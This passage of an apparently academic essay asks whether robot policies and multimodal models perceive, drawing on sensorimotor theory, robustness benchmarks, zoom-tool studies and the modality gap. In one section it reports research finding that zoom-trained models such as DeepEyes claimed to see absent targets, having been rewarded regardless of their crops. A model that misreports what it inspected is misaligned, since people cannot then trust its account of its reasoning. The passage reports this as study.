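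Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour for espresso making and for folding varied clothes, and roughly halved the failure rate. The training data included people's corrections, so the robot's own experience does not account for the whole gain. But Amin and colleagues note that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and do little for subtler qualities such as speed, so the robot's own attempts probably explain much of the gain in speed. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a larger gain on four other tasks, from about 30% success to about 90% within 200 attempts.

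π0.7 later matched the policies that had practised, on the same tasks, and achieved more successes per hour at box building and varied laundry. It had learned partly from recordings of their practice, and a version trained without any earlier policies' attempts did significantly worse. So one policy can practise and another can copy the recordings, and the two can end up about equally skilled. Degenaar and O'Regan, who judge a system by its present skill, would have to treat them alike. A theorist who requires a history of interaction could count only the policy that practised as a perceiver, even though the other folds laundry at least as well.

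### Predicting pictures and movements together

Another recent design, the world-action model, predicts future pictures as well as movements. It learns

P(*O*, *A* | *o*, *ℓ*),

where *o* is the current observation and *O* is the series of pictures expected to follow. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* describes such models as replacing the vision-language model with a video model, which supplies expectations about how scenes change. Unlike V-JEPA 2-AC, they produce the movement themselves.

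In November 2026, NVIDIA announced GR00T 2, a model of this kind (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*). *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports that its training data included about 403,000 hours of first-person human video and 23,500 hours of people operating robots. As the researchers added more human video, average progress on 72 real robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%. On 50 tasks new to the robot, the model succeeded 40% of the time without examples and 95% after five demonstrations.

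Human video contains no robot commands, so this is further evidence that recordings of people's movements can teach much of what a robot needs. Unlike a video predictor, the joint design also links each prediction to a movement the robot is about to make. But the prediction need not guide the movement. Kadam and Parsa describe one model, Unified Video Action, that learns both but can act without generating the predicted images. In such a model, prediction may be useful only during training.

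### When the camera or the arm starts somewhere else

A policy that has mastered how its view depends on its movements should cope with some changes to the camera or the arm. LIBERO-Plus, the robustness test by Fei and colleagues, modifies LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. It tests this ability by moving the camera that films the scene or starting the arm in a different pose.

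Later studies used the same test. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports results for the policy ABot-M0, and *ΔWAM* (2026) for a world-action model. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a policy, MCF-Proto, that expresses each movement relative to the current observation instead of in fixed coordinates. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, and a dash means no figure is given here.

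| Policy | Standard conditions | Camera moved | Different starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, an ancestor of π0.7 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 |
| RIPT-VLA, trained by reinforcement | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8 | 65.7 | 60.8 |
| MCF-Proto | – | 69.7 | 66.0 |
| ΔWAM | – | 60.9 | 96.2 |

ΔWAM shows that a policy can learn to cope with an unfamiliar starting pose, but moving the camera remains a problem, even for policies that do well overall. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ranked fourth of fourteen on LIBERO-Plus but succeeded in only 9.8% of the camera tests.

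RIPT-VLA was trained with reinforcement learning, yet it was no more robust than OpenVLA-OFT, which was trained by imitation. This is probably because a policy learns to cope only with what varies during training. If the camera stays in one place, even thousands of attempts don't train the policy to handle a change in the camera's position.

The wrist camera complicates these results. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) points out that the test does not move this camera, so a policy can ignore the altered outer view and rely on the wrist view. The study therefore hides the wrist view to measure robustness to changes in the outer camera alone. This suits its purpose, but the wrist camera is the one whose view changes with the robot's own movements. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outer camera, three policies still succeeded in 43%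 to 67% of attempts, but success fell almost to zero when every camera was blacked out. The policies were evidently using the view from a camera that they themselves moved.

Other results suggest that some policies mostly repeat movements tied to familiar scenes. Fei and colleagues found that success dropped sharply when they moved the target object, and that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one set of tasks without an instruction as with one. When they changed an instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, the policies still tended to pick up the soup. π0.7 is better at following instructions that go against its training data, so not all policies have this weakness.

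Failing the camera tests doesn't prove that a policy doesn't perceive. People wearing prisms also miss at first, even though they can see. But they improve with practice, while a policy's weights normally stay fixed. A fairer comparison would measure whether a policy's aim improves over several movements after the camera has moved.

Evidence on recovery from disturbance is less direct. The practised policy made espresso for 13 hours straight, and GR00T 2, with a reasoning model checking its work, assembled each of three toys 97 or 98 times in 100. A robot could hardly do this without correcting some slips, but a count of successes doesn't show how many slips occurred. The starting-pose test is more direct evidence, because a pushed arm is also in a position absent from the demonstrations.

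### What robot training does to the visual features

Developers have often had to protect a vision-language model's visual features during robot training. If acting turned a recogniser into a perceiver by reorganising its vision, that training should improve the features. Kadam and Parsa report that attaching an untrained action expert can damage what the model has learned about the meaning of pictures and words. In knowledge insulation, the expert takes the model's internal activity as input, but its errors do not change the model's weights. π0.7 uses this method. Its vision-language model still learns from robot data by predicting a coded version of the movements, so its features can still change.

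Among NVIDIA's earlier GR00T models, N1.5 kept the vision-language model frozen, while N1.6 trained that model's top four layers. The two versions also differed in their data and design, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of freezing.

*V-JEPA Policy* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer test of what frozen features can support. The researchers kept a video encoder from the V-JEPA family unchanged and trained only the networks that predict future codes and produce movements. The policy succeeded in 97.25% of attempts on LIBERO and 79.25% on LIBERO-Plus. First training the predictor on robot videos with instructions but no action labels raised the LIBERO-Plus score to 91.5%, while longer training on the task demonstrations raised it only to 81.64%.

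Features learned without any control over a camera can support skilled movement, and further passive training can help more than further imitation. The kind of passive training also matters. With the rest of the system held the same, V-JEPA's codes worked better than features trained to distinguish or reconstruct images, especially under changed conditions. The main comparison was between different frozen features, so these results don't rule out that robot training could improve the encoder.

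### A perceiver or a recogniser with a motor

The frozen encoder seems to support the view that developers have merely attached a controller to an unchanged recogniser. General-purpose models also support this view. 易 reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on a set of robot tasks, though each decision took 18.56 seconds. At that speed, the robot works more like someone who plans each move from a new photograph than like someone who watches her hand.

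But an unchanged encoder leaves open whether the policy perceives, because the candidate for perceiving is again the whole system. The missile could track its target without any change to its camera. How the parts connect also matters. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* attributes a difference in robustness to how the vision-language model's output reaches the rest of the policy, not to the vision-language model itself.

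The strongest argument that a policy such as π0.7 perceives is that it meets several of O'Regan and Noë's conditions at once. It moves some of its own cameras, encounters sensorimotor laws of both classes, and uses the images to guide its next actions. By the standard they applied to the missile, it has some mastery of the contingencies of folding a shirt. Its mastery is narrower than a person's, and on Netland's view skill alone would not be enough for perception.

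Four experiments would help decide between the two descriptions. In the simplest, researchers would freeze the camera images after the first moment of each attempt. If the robot still succeeded, its vision would only be selecting a movement, which a recogniser could also do. Researchers could also replace the images with a list of the objects in view and their positions, updated several times a second. A policy that did equally well with the list would need vision for little more than recognising and locating objects.

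A third experiment would copy the mismatch test from the mouse corridor. Researchers would briefly freeze the wrist camera's view while the arm is moving, then replay the same pictures while the arm is still. A policy that has learned how its own movements change the view should respond to the freeze mainly when the arm is moving. Comparing policies with frozen and trainable visual encoders would show whether robot training puts this knowledge into the visual features or only into the action expert.

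The last test would turn the outer camera halfway through a task. π0.7 receives several seconds of earlier images and joint positions, so it has some of the information needed to infer how its movements relate to its view after the turn. If its next few reaches became more accurate while its weights stayed fixed, it would be hard to defend describing it as a recogniser with a motor.

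## Attention, glimpses and zoom tools as ways of looking

A robot policy can change its view by moving an arm, while a model that receives a single photograph may still select part of it and process that part more closely. In some models this selection changes the model's next input, while in others it only changes how the model weighs its existing input. This difference matters for whether the model can be said to explore.

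### Attention inside the model

Most multimodal language models are transformers. Such a model cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a code. As it writes each word, it scores how relevant every patch is and mixes the codes accordingly:

mixture = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>*, with *w<sub>i</sub>* = e^(*a<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ e^(*a<sub>j</sub>*),

where *v<sub>i</sub>* is the code for patch *i* and *a<sub>i</sub>* is its score. If three patches score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79% of the weight and the others about 11% each. For the next word, the scores may favour a different patch.

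Changing the attention weights cannot add detail that the codes lack. If a street sign covers too few pixels to read, the model cannot make it legible by attending to it. In Buhrmann and colleagues' terms, a shift of attention does not change the sensor state *s*, so the model has no relation between movement and stimulation to master. People do something similar when they attend to the edge of their visual field without moving their eyes.

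Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, are more open to the idea that attention could be a way of looking. They agree that current models encode a picture only once, but suggest that a model's attention may move among the patches as it reasons, so that what it finds in one place guides where it attends next. For them, whether models do this well enough to count as active observers is a question about behaviour. Testing behaviour is a sensible way to assess a skill, but a model could pass such a test without ever changing its own input.

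### Models that choose their next glimpse

*Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) describes a network that never receives the whole picture in detail. It takes a series of glimpses and chooses where each one after the first will fall. In one version, a glimpse consists of three square patches with the same centre, 12, 24 and 48 pixels wide. The program shrinks the two larger patches to 12 by 12, so the centre stays sharp and the surroundings get coarser, roughly as on a retina. The network receives 432 numbers per glimpse (3 × 144), while the full 60 by 60 picture has 3,600.

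The network combines each glimpse and its location with a running summary of earlier ones, and uses the summary to choose the next location. Nobody labels the best places to look. If the network names the digit in the picture correctly, it gets a reward *R* of 1, and otherwise 0. Training then changes the weights in proportion to

(*R* − *b*) ∇log *p*(*l*),

where *l* is a location it chose, *p*(*l*) is the probability it gave that location, and *b* is the reward it could expect. If *b* is 0.7, a correct answer makes the chosen locations somewhat more likely (+0.3) and a wrong answer makes them much less likely (−0.7).

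On small pictures of handwritten digits, a network given one random 8-by-8-pixel glimpse was wrong 42.9% of the time. The error fell to 6.3% with two glimpses and 1.3% with six, about the same as a simple network that received the whole picture. Mnih and colleagues did not report results for six random glimpses, so these figures do not show how much of the gain came from choosing where to look. The advantage over ordinary networks was clearer on larger pictures cluttered with fragments of other digits, where eight glimpses gave an error of 10.8%, compared with 16.5% for a small convolutional network that processed the whole picture.

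They also trained a version to catch a falling ball with a paddle on a small screen. It could locate the ball precisely only when the sharp centre of its glimpse covered the ball. The network learned to follow the ball, although it was rewarded only for catching it. The best version caught about 85% of balls. The network resembles O'Regan and Noë's missile because it keeps a target in view and uses what it receives to act.

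*Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021) describes a successor by Ba and colleagues that starts from a coarse copy of the whole picture and then finds several objects in turn. *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to modern networks. Its system, AdaptiveNN, also begins with a coarse glance, then selects small regions to process with a large network. A second network estimates how much further looking would improve the answer, and the system stops when the estimate falls below a threshold. Training rewards each fixation for how much it reduces the error, so AdaptiveNN learns to look where it will gain useful information, which V-JEPA 2-AC's planner had no incentive to do.

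On ImageNet, AdaptiveNN matched a standard network's 81.6% accuracy with less than a fifth of the computation. It needed 28 times less computation to recognise signs in road scenes. It often fixated on the heads of animals and, as people do, on faces and hands. The main benefit was the reduced computation, since a network that processed the whole picture could be just as accurate.

These networks are not passive in use, because their choices determine their next input. Even in training, they control which parts of each picture they receive, although people took the pictures.

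### Zoom tools and a blurred sign

A multimodal language model can get a similar ability from a tool. According to OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), o3 and o4-mini could crop, enlarge and rotate a user's picture while reasoning. The models received the result as new input and could then use the tool again. OpenAI reported that this approach reached 95.7% on V\*, a test of finding small details in large pictures. The company also acknowledged that the models made needless tool calls and sometimes misread a picture they had cropped correctly.

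Suppose a person uploads a street photograph 4,000 pixels wide and the model receives a copy 1,000 pixels wide. A sign that covers 180 pixels in the original covers only 45 in the copy, or about 5 per letter. The model tentatively answers that the sign reads "HILL LANE", but the first letter is unclear. It then calls the zoom tool, which cuts a region 500 pixels wide around the sign from the original and returns it at a width of 1,000 pixels. The model now has 180 measured pixels across the sign instead of 45, and it corrects its answer to "MILL LANE".

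The extra detail comes from the original file. Enlarging the small copy would have made the letters bigger without adding any new measurements. If the photographer's hand had shaken, no crop would help much, though a pedestrian could still walk up to the sign.

A simple law describes the tool. If a crop starts at position *x*₀ and has width *w*, and the tool returns it at width *W*, a point at *x* moves to

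*x′* = (*x* − *x*₀) × *W*/*w*.

This formula does not include an object's distance from the camera. In the example *W*/*w* is 2, so the sign and a wall far behind it both double in size. But when someone walks *d* metres towards an object *Z* metres away, the object's image grows by a factor of *Z*/(*Z* − *d*). If the sign is 10 metres away and the wall 30, walking 5 metres doubles the size of the sign's image but enlarges the wall's by only 20%.

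| What happens | Cropping a photograph | Turning a camera | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things shift left when the view moves right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The selected part grows and the rest drops out | Yes | Only with a zoom lens | Yes, when approaching |
| Near things shift or grow more than far ones | No | No, if it turns about the lens | Yes |
| A hidden side comes into view | No | No | Yes |
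| The view can pass the edge of the first picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| A second look can show what has changed | No | Yes | Yes |

Cropping therefore follows some laws much like the apparatus-related ones. It resembles turning and zooming a camera, but only within the frame of a photograph taken at one moment. Rotating the photograph resembles tilting one's head. But the object-related laws that would apply in the street are missing, because nothing the model does to the photograph changes the angle from which the sign is seen.

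Some robots can move their cameras to get a different view. *ActiveScale* (Li, 2026) describes a system that learns to do this when a fixed view leaves something hidden. *TAVIS* (2026), a benchmark for robots that control their gaze, includes a task in which the robot looks at a cue card before reaching. Gaze control raised success on this task by 28 percentage points for one robot and 45 for another, but it lowered the first robot's success on a different task by 23 points.

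### The ActiveVision benchmark

Zhang and colleagues released ActiveVision in July 2026 to test whether models return to a picture as they reason. It has 17 tasks in three families. Five involve scanning, such as counting separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Five involve following a path, such as tracing a rope through its crossings. Seven involve comparing details, such as counting pieces of cloth whose outline matches a template.

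A program draws each puzzle with randomly generated shapes, positions and curves, which a short description cannot capture. An image generator then makes the drawing look like a photograph. The test uses five pictures per task, 85 in total, and an answer must be exactly right. Three people took the test without help. The first six models in the table had no tools, while the coding agents could write and run vision programs and view the results.

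| System | Correct answers (of 85) | Accuracy | Correct on path-following (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 10.6% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 | 8.2% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 5.9% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 4.7% | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 3.5% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 2.4% | 0 |
| Coding agent with Claude Fable 5 | 43 | 50.6% | 10 |
| Coding agent with GPT-5.5 | 32 | 37.6% | 1 |
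| Coding agent with Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 | 24.7% | 3 |
| People (average) | 81.7 | 96.1% | 25 |

More reasoning helped little. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning from none to the maximum increased its score from 2.4% to 10.6%, at nearly a hundred times the cost per picture. It also scored 2.4% without the picture. The models' mistakes suggest that they did not search the pictures thoroughly. They missed a larger share of the items as scenes grew more crowded. When listing the steps along a path, they usually went wrong at the first or second. In two tasks that asked which parts of a pair of pictures differed, some runs produced the answer "none" almost every time.

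The gap between people and models is far too large to be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rank the models. Nine correct answers out of 85 fit a true success rate between about 6% and 19%. Results for single tasks are even less certain because each task has only five puzzles. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 tasks, but a model that can solve 30% of a task's puzzles would still fail all five about one time in six. The scores also predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they are weak evidence about the best current models.

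It is also unclear why the models failed. They may not have returned to the relevant patches, or the codes for those patches may have been too coarse to trace a thin rope. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a model sharp crops along the rope in the right order. If it still failed to trace the rope, coarse codes would not be the whole problem.

The coding agents could get new views, and about half of their tool calls were for viewing images, but they evidently lacked the skill to use those views well. They often missed errors that a new view should have revealed. In one maze, an agent's program mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor. The agent drew the resulting path over the photograph and accepted it, although the path ran through the hedge. The agents took 12 to 15 minutes per picture, while people took about half a minute.

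Newer models also differ widely in how much they inspect a picture. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on 161 questions about scientific images, with tools for running code and inspecting the images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls. Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, at 64%. In Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), where models produce documents from drawings, scans and other visual files, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 57%.

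### What training with a zoom tool teaches

If choosing its own views improved a model's vision, training with a zoom tool should teach it something that training without one does not. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained two multimodal models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, to use a crop-and-zoom tool to answer questions about detailed pictures, and rewarded them only for correct final answers. They tested each model with and without the tool at regular points in training.

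More than 70% of the change in performance also appeared when the model had no tool. As a control, Ma and colleagues also trained the models without the tool. When tested without it, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% after this training and 63.6% after training with the tool, while Qwen3-VL scored 67.8% and 68.1%. Controlling the crops during training therefore gave the models no clear advantage in processing a whole picture. The visual encoder was frozen throughout, so the result does not show whether such control could improve the encoder.

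The tool did correct 187 of Qwen3-VL's answers, and in 174 of those cases human and AI judges agreed that the model had used the crop as a person would. For Qwen2.5-VL, they agreed on this for 52 of the 82 corrected answers. The researchers also examined 99 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong both without the tool and after using it. In 52 of these, the model had cropped the wrong place. In 37, the crop contained the answer but the model still got it wrong, and in the other 10 the target remained hard to make out.

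### Whether the crop affects the answer

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, replaced models' crops with crops from the wrong part of the picture. On the V\* benchmark, this lowered the accuracy of the models DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner by 1.1 and 1.6 percentage points. Inserting mistakes into their written reasoning lowered it by 13.1 and 8.2 points.

This suggests that the models relied more on their text than on their crops. But the researchers kept the original text when they changed the crops, and it may already have described what the original crops showed. A model that had written "the umbrella is red" after a good crop could still answer correctly without that crop.

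In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by swapping the first crop before the model generated its next comment. They then checked whether the model's output included a claim to see the target.

| Model | Said the target was there when it was not | Said the target was missing when it was there |
|---|---|---|
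| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTWI | 2.2% | 8.7% |

The first three models used their tools on more than 94% of questions, but zooming improved their accuracy by at most 3 points. Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes' training to find out why. The model's accuracy on V\* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, but the rate at which it reported seeing an absent target also rose, from 51.7% to 100%. They suggest that many training questions had become answerable without zooming, so the model received the reward whether or not it used the crop.

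Their own model, FaithTWI, trained on questions for which

(accuracy with the correct crop) − (accuracy with the whole picture alone) ≥ *δ*,

where *δ* is a minimum benefit. They repeated this selection as the model improved, so that zooming stayed useful. FaithTWI was much better at telling whether a crop contained the target, and it scored 90.1% on V\*, compared with 78.5% for the model it started from. Liu and colleagues instead reward small crops from which another model can work out the answer. After this training, wrong crops lowered accuracy on V\* by 3.7 points. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) similarly uses a judge model to check whether each crop contains enough evidence. The failure to use crops thus seems to depend largely on what training rewards.

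### Looking at a picture or retrieving information

One can argue that all of this is only information retrieval. The picture file never changes, and it already contains everything a crop can reveal. A model with enough computing power could process the whole file at full resolution and would not need to crop. A program that searches an archive also makes a request, receives new input and uses it to choose the next request, but nobody would say it sees the archive.

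*VISTA* (He, 2026) describes a system that lets a model retrieve exact copies of its earlier observations and rearrange them as it reasons. With it, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency score on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 rose from 40.68 to a perfect 100. But retrieving an old screen cannot reveal what has happened since. To find out, the model has to make a move and receive a new screen.

But cropping changes the input more predictably than searching an archive does, which matters on the sensorimotor account. If the model moves its crop slightly to the right, everything in it shifts left by a predictable amount and most of the old view remains, whereas changing one word of an archive search may return entirely different documents. Changing the crop's position or size can therefore serve as a movement with a lawful effect on the input.

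People examine photographs in much the same way. Someone who moves a magnifying glass over an aerial photograph gets no parallax from the houses and cannot see behind them, but she is plainly looking at the photograph. A critic can reply that she, like a film viewer, draws on a lifetime of moving around real things, which the model lacks. That is a good reason to doubt that the model sees houses as she does, but a weaker reason to deny that it is looking at the picture.

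Looking is therefore the better comparison, provided the model has some mastery of the law. DeepEyes apparently had none, since it kept reporting that its target was visible whatever the crop contained. FaithTWI has a stronger case for mastery, because it usually detected when a crop had missed the target.

A version of the prism experiment would test this mastery more directly. Researchers could alter the tool so that every crop landed 200 pixels to the right of the requested place. A model that had mastered cropping should detect that the crop was misplaced by comparing it with the whole picture, then request one further left. After a few crops, it should correct for the error in advance. Success would show skill in exploring a photograph, but the model would still have no way to explore the scene itself.

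## What counts as a separate sense in a multimodal model

Engineers call text, images and audio "modalities", a word psychologists use for the senses. To an engineer, a modality is a data format, usually with its own encoder. A model that takes images and audio has two modalities of this kind, but it may not have two senses, or any.

### Senses as laws of movement

The nineteenth-century physiologist Johannes Müller held that signals cause visual sensations because they travel along the visual nerves. O'Regan and Noë object that this leaves the difference between the senses unexplained, because Müller does not say what makes activity in those nerves visual. They propose that the senses differ in the laws linking movement to stimulation. They point out that riding a horse feels different from riding a motorcycle, and that nobody explains this difference by an "essence" of horse riding.

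| Movement | What the eyes receive | What the ears receive |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the eyes | The image shifts and distorts | No change |
| Blinking | The image goes blank | No change |
| Turning the head | The image shifts | The timing between the ears changes |
| Approaching the source | The image expands | The sound gets louder, but its pitch hardly changes |

The laws of hearing are as exact as those of vision. If the ears are a distance *d* apart and a distant sound comes from an angle *θ* to one side, it reaches the far ear later by roughly

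*t* = *d* sin *θ* / *c*,

where *c* is the speed of sound, about 340 metres per second. With ears 20 centimetres apart, turning the head 30 degrees away from the source changes the delay from zero to 0.3 milliseconds. Halving the distance to a small source in the open raises its level by 6 decibels. Walking towards it raises the pitch by only about 0.4%, when a semitone is 6%.

Sensory substitution gives the proposal some support. A device converts a camera's picture into a pattern of vibrations on the skin, and O'Regan and Noë report that people can apparently have visual experiences this way. The organ is the skin and the stimulus is pressure, but the pattern shifts when the camera turns and grows when the user approaches an object, just like a visual image.

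Hearing through headphones is harder for the proposal to explain. When a listener wearing them turns her head, the difference in when sound reaches each ear stays the same, yet she still hears. A sensorimotor theorist can answer that she keeps her mastery of how sound changes with movement, which she exercises when she isn't wearing headphones, and that the music often seems to be inside her head rather than in the room. That answer is reasonable for the listener, but it doesn't apply to a model that has only ever received recordings.

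### The older criteria

The philosopher H. P. Grice considered four ways to distinguish the senses: by the properties perceived, the character of the experience, the physical stimulus and the sense organ (*The Senses*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). *On the Nature of the Senses* (Gray, 2012) notes that it is unclear whether Grice was describing how people distinguish the senses or recommending a method.

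Each criterion has problems. Matthen, in *The Individuation of the Senses*, points out that people both see and feel shape, and that it is circular to call colour a visual property because we see it. We can't use the character of experience to identify a honeybee's vision, because nobody knows what its experience is like, if it has any. Classifying by organ or stimulus splits things that most people count as one. The flavour of a chocolate mint, for example, combines sweetness from the tongue, chocolate from smell receptors in the nose and coolness from a nerve in the face.

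Brian Keeley used only criteria that a scientist can check, such as the physical energy involved and the path from organ to brain. Fulkerson, in *What Counts as Touch?*, notes that Keeley explicitly gives experience no role, which makes his view useful for other animals. This also makes the view easier to apply to machines. Keeley also requires that the system evolved specifically for its task. People feel something when they touch a battery with their tongue, but unlike sharks they have no electrical sense, because nothing in them evolved to extract information from the current. Similarly, an image classifier would not gain a sense of hearing if someone gave it a picture of a sound's frequencies.

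Macpherson (2010), in *Taxonomising the senses*, keeps all the criteria and treats them as dimensions of a space in which each sense has a position, so senses can differ by degree. O'Callaghan (2021) notes that there is no satisfactory account of what makes two senses distinct, and proposes treating each sense as a set of perceptual capacities that can overlap with another's.

Matthen's own account is the closest to O'Regan and Noë's. He distinguishes the senses by the activities they involve, such as turning an object over to look at it or moving around to locate a sound. Activities belong to the same sense if each can check everything the others detect. Looking and touching can check each other on shape but not on colour, so they belong to different senses.

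### Three models under each criterion

An image-text model has one encoder for pictures and another for captions. In a model with a shared token stream, such as the one *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes, a vision encoder, an audio encoder and a text tokenizer feed a single transformer. A model that generates video with sound learns from recordings of both, but in its basic form it receives only a written prompt when it runs.

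| Criterion | Image-text model | Shared token stream | Generator of video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ | An encoder each for pictures and text | Separate encoders, then a shared network | Handles both kinds of recording in training, only a prompt in use |
| Physical stimulus | Recorded light; none for text | Recorded light and sound; none for text | Recorded light and sound in training, none in use |
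| Properties detected | Many shared; exact shades mainly in pictures, negation mainly in text | The same, plus pitch and loudness | Colour and shape; pitch and loudness |
| Character of experience | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Laws linking its movement to stimulation | None | None | None |

Text is the weakest candidate for a sense. Matthen requires a sense to have transducers, which turn physical energy into a signal about that energy. The eye's rod cells do this with light, but nothing does it for a caption, which reaches the model as symbols. People also have no separate sense for text, since they read with their eyes or fingertips.

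A shared transformer is no reason to deny that a model has separate senses. People's sight and hearing also start separately and combine later. For example, when a film shows someone saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", viewers hear "da".

On criteria like Keeley's, a model with a shared token stream has something like two senses, one for light and one for sound, provided that design by engineers can count in place of evolution. Macpherson's approach is probably the most informative for machines, because it can place the model near human vision on some dimensions and far from it on others.

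Under the sensorimotor criterion, a passive model has no senses. Nothing it does changes the pixels or sound it receives, so its inputs differ only in their statistics. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, for instance, while a sound wave rises and falls many times a second. A model can sort its inputs by such differences, but it could also sort share prices from rainfall records, which nobody would call two senses.

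### Why image and text codes stay apart

The internal codes of image-text models seem to offer evidence of separate senses. *Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that image codes and caption codes occupy different regions of the shared space, even though training brings matching pictures and captions together. Researchers call this separation the modality gap.

The gap has a duller explanation. Training compares each picture with every caption in a batch, and gives the right caption the probability

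*P* = e^(*a*/*τ*) / Σ e^(*a<sub>j</sub>*/*τ*),

where *a* is the picture's similarity to its own caption, *a<sub>j</sub>* is its similarity to caption *j*, and *τ* is a number called the temperature. Suppose there are two captions, with similarities of 0.30 (right) and 0.25 (wrong). At a temperature of 0.01, the right caption gets a probability of 99.3%, so training has little reason to bring it any closer to the picture. At a temperature of 1, it gets only 51%, and the model has to separate the two similarities much further.

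Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, tested whether the modality gap requires different kinds of data. They gave two encoders with identical starting weights differently altered copies of the same handwritten digits. A simple classifier identified which encoder had produced a code 100% of the time at a low temperature, but only about half the time, as expected by chance, at high temperatures. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) had already proposed the name "contrastive gap", after the training method.

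With real pictures and captions, the classifier was right 99.98% of the time at the usual low temperature and 50.12% at a high one. But at the high temperature, the model ranked the right caption first for only 50% of pictures, down from 76%. When Mager and colleagues instead added a few codes of the same kind to the wrong answers, the classifier's accuracy fell to 74% and the model matched captions as well as before. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) describes a way to close the gap after training. If a gap between codes meant separate senses, the two digit encoders would have had different senses, and changing the temperature would have merged them.

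### Many kinds of input in one space

Kurpath, Kaithakkodan and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Embed-Mini*, train another model to place text, speech, other audio, images, video and documents in a single space. They keep a text encoder fixed, write a detailed caption for each recording or picture, and train the model to give the item the same code that the encoder gives its caption.

A model trained to match sounds and images with captions can place a barking sound and a photograph of a dog close together in its embedding space because their captions are similar. This is useful for search, but it doesn't show that the model has a single sense. A person can recognise a dog by sight or by sound and still have two separate senses. Captions seldom describe how a sound would change if the listener turned her head, so training on them does little to make the model retain the information that O'Regan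 and Noë use to distinguish the senses.

### Whether different data lead to the same representation

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a more ambitious idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis: networks that learn from different kinds of data come to represent the world in similar ways as they grow, even without joint training. If so, it might hardly matter which "senses" a model has.

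The usual test compares a vision model with a language model on a set of captioned pictures. For each picture and its caption, it finds the 10 pictures the vision model places nearest and the 10 captions the language model places nearest, then counts how many pairs appear in both lists. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found an average overlap of 13.5% with 1,024 pairs, but 0.8% with 15 million. Two vision models or two language models still overlapped by 35% to 62% in the larger collections. The overlap between text and audio, and between text and video, fell similarly as those collections grew.

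The overlap between the vision and language models stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest 10 items. The models therefore group items into similar broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. For a picture of a car, for example, the vision model's nearest match may be another car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Longer captions increased the overlap only up to 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues compare the models to animals that live in partly overlapping perceptual worlds.

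Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues defend part of the hypothesis in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026). With clean, informative captions, more capable language models agreed more with a vision model. The overlap exceeded 30%, compared with about 50% for two models of the same kind. However, the study used 1,024 pairs at a time, so its result concerns the broad agreement that Koepke and colleagues also accept.

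In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) proved that separately trained models converge on the same representation, apart from a rotation of the whole space, if each trains on pairs of observations of the same scene, such as two photographs or two captions. The theorem covers an idealised version of the family of models that includes V-JEPA. In their experiments, a text model with 109 million weights, trained on such pairs, agreed more closely with a vision model than a language model with 72 billion weights did.

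The theorem treats the viewpoint of a photograph and the wording of a caption as "nuisance". When two photographs show the same scene from different viewpoints, the model learns to discard the viewpoint. Balestriero and LeCun add that the viewpoint is a nuisance only for alignment, because a model that acts through a camera must keep track of it. This kind of convergence is therefore compatible with the sensorimotor criterion, since the models agree about what is in the scene after discarding much of what would distinguish seeing it from hearing it.

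### Sound and image under the same command

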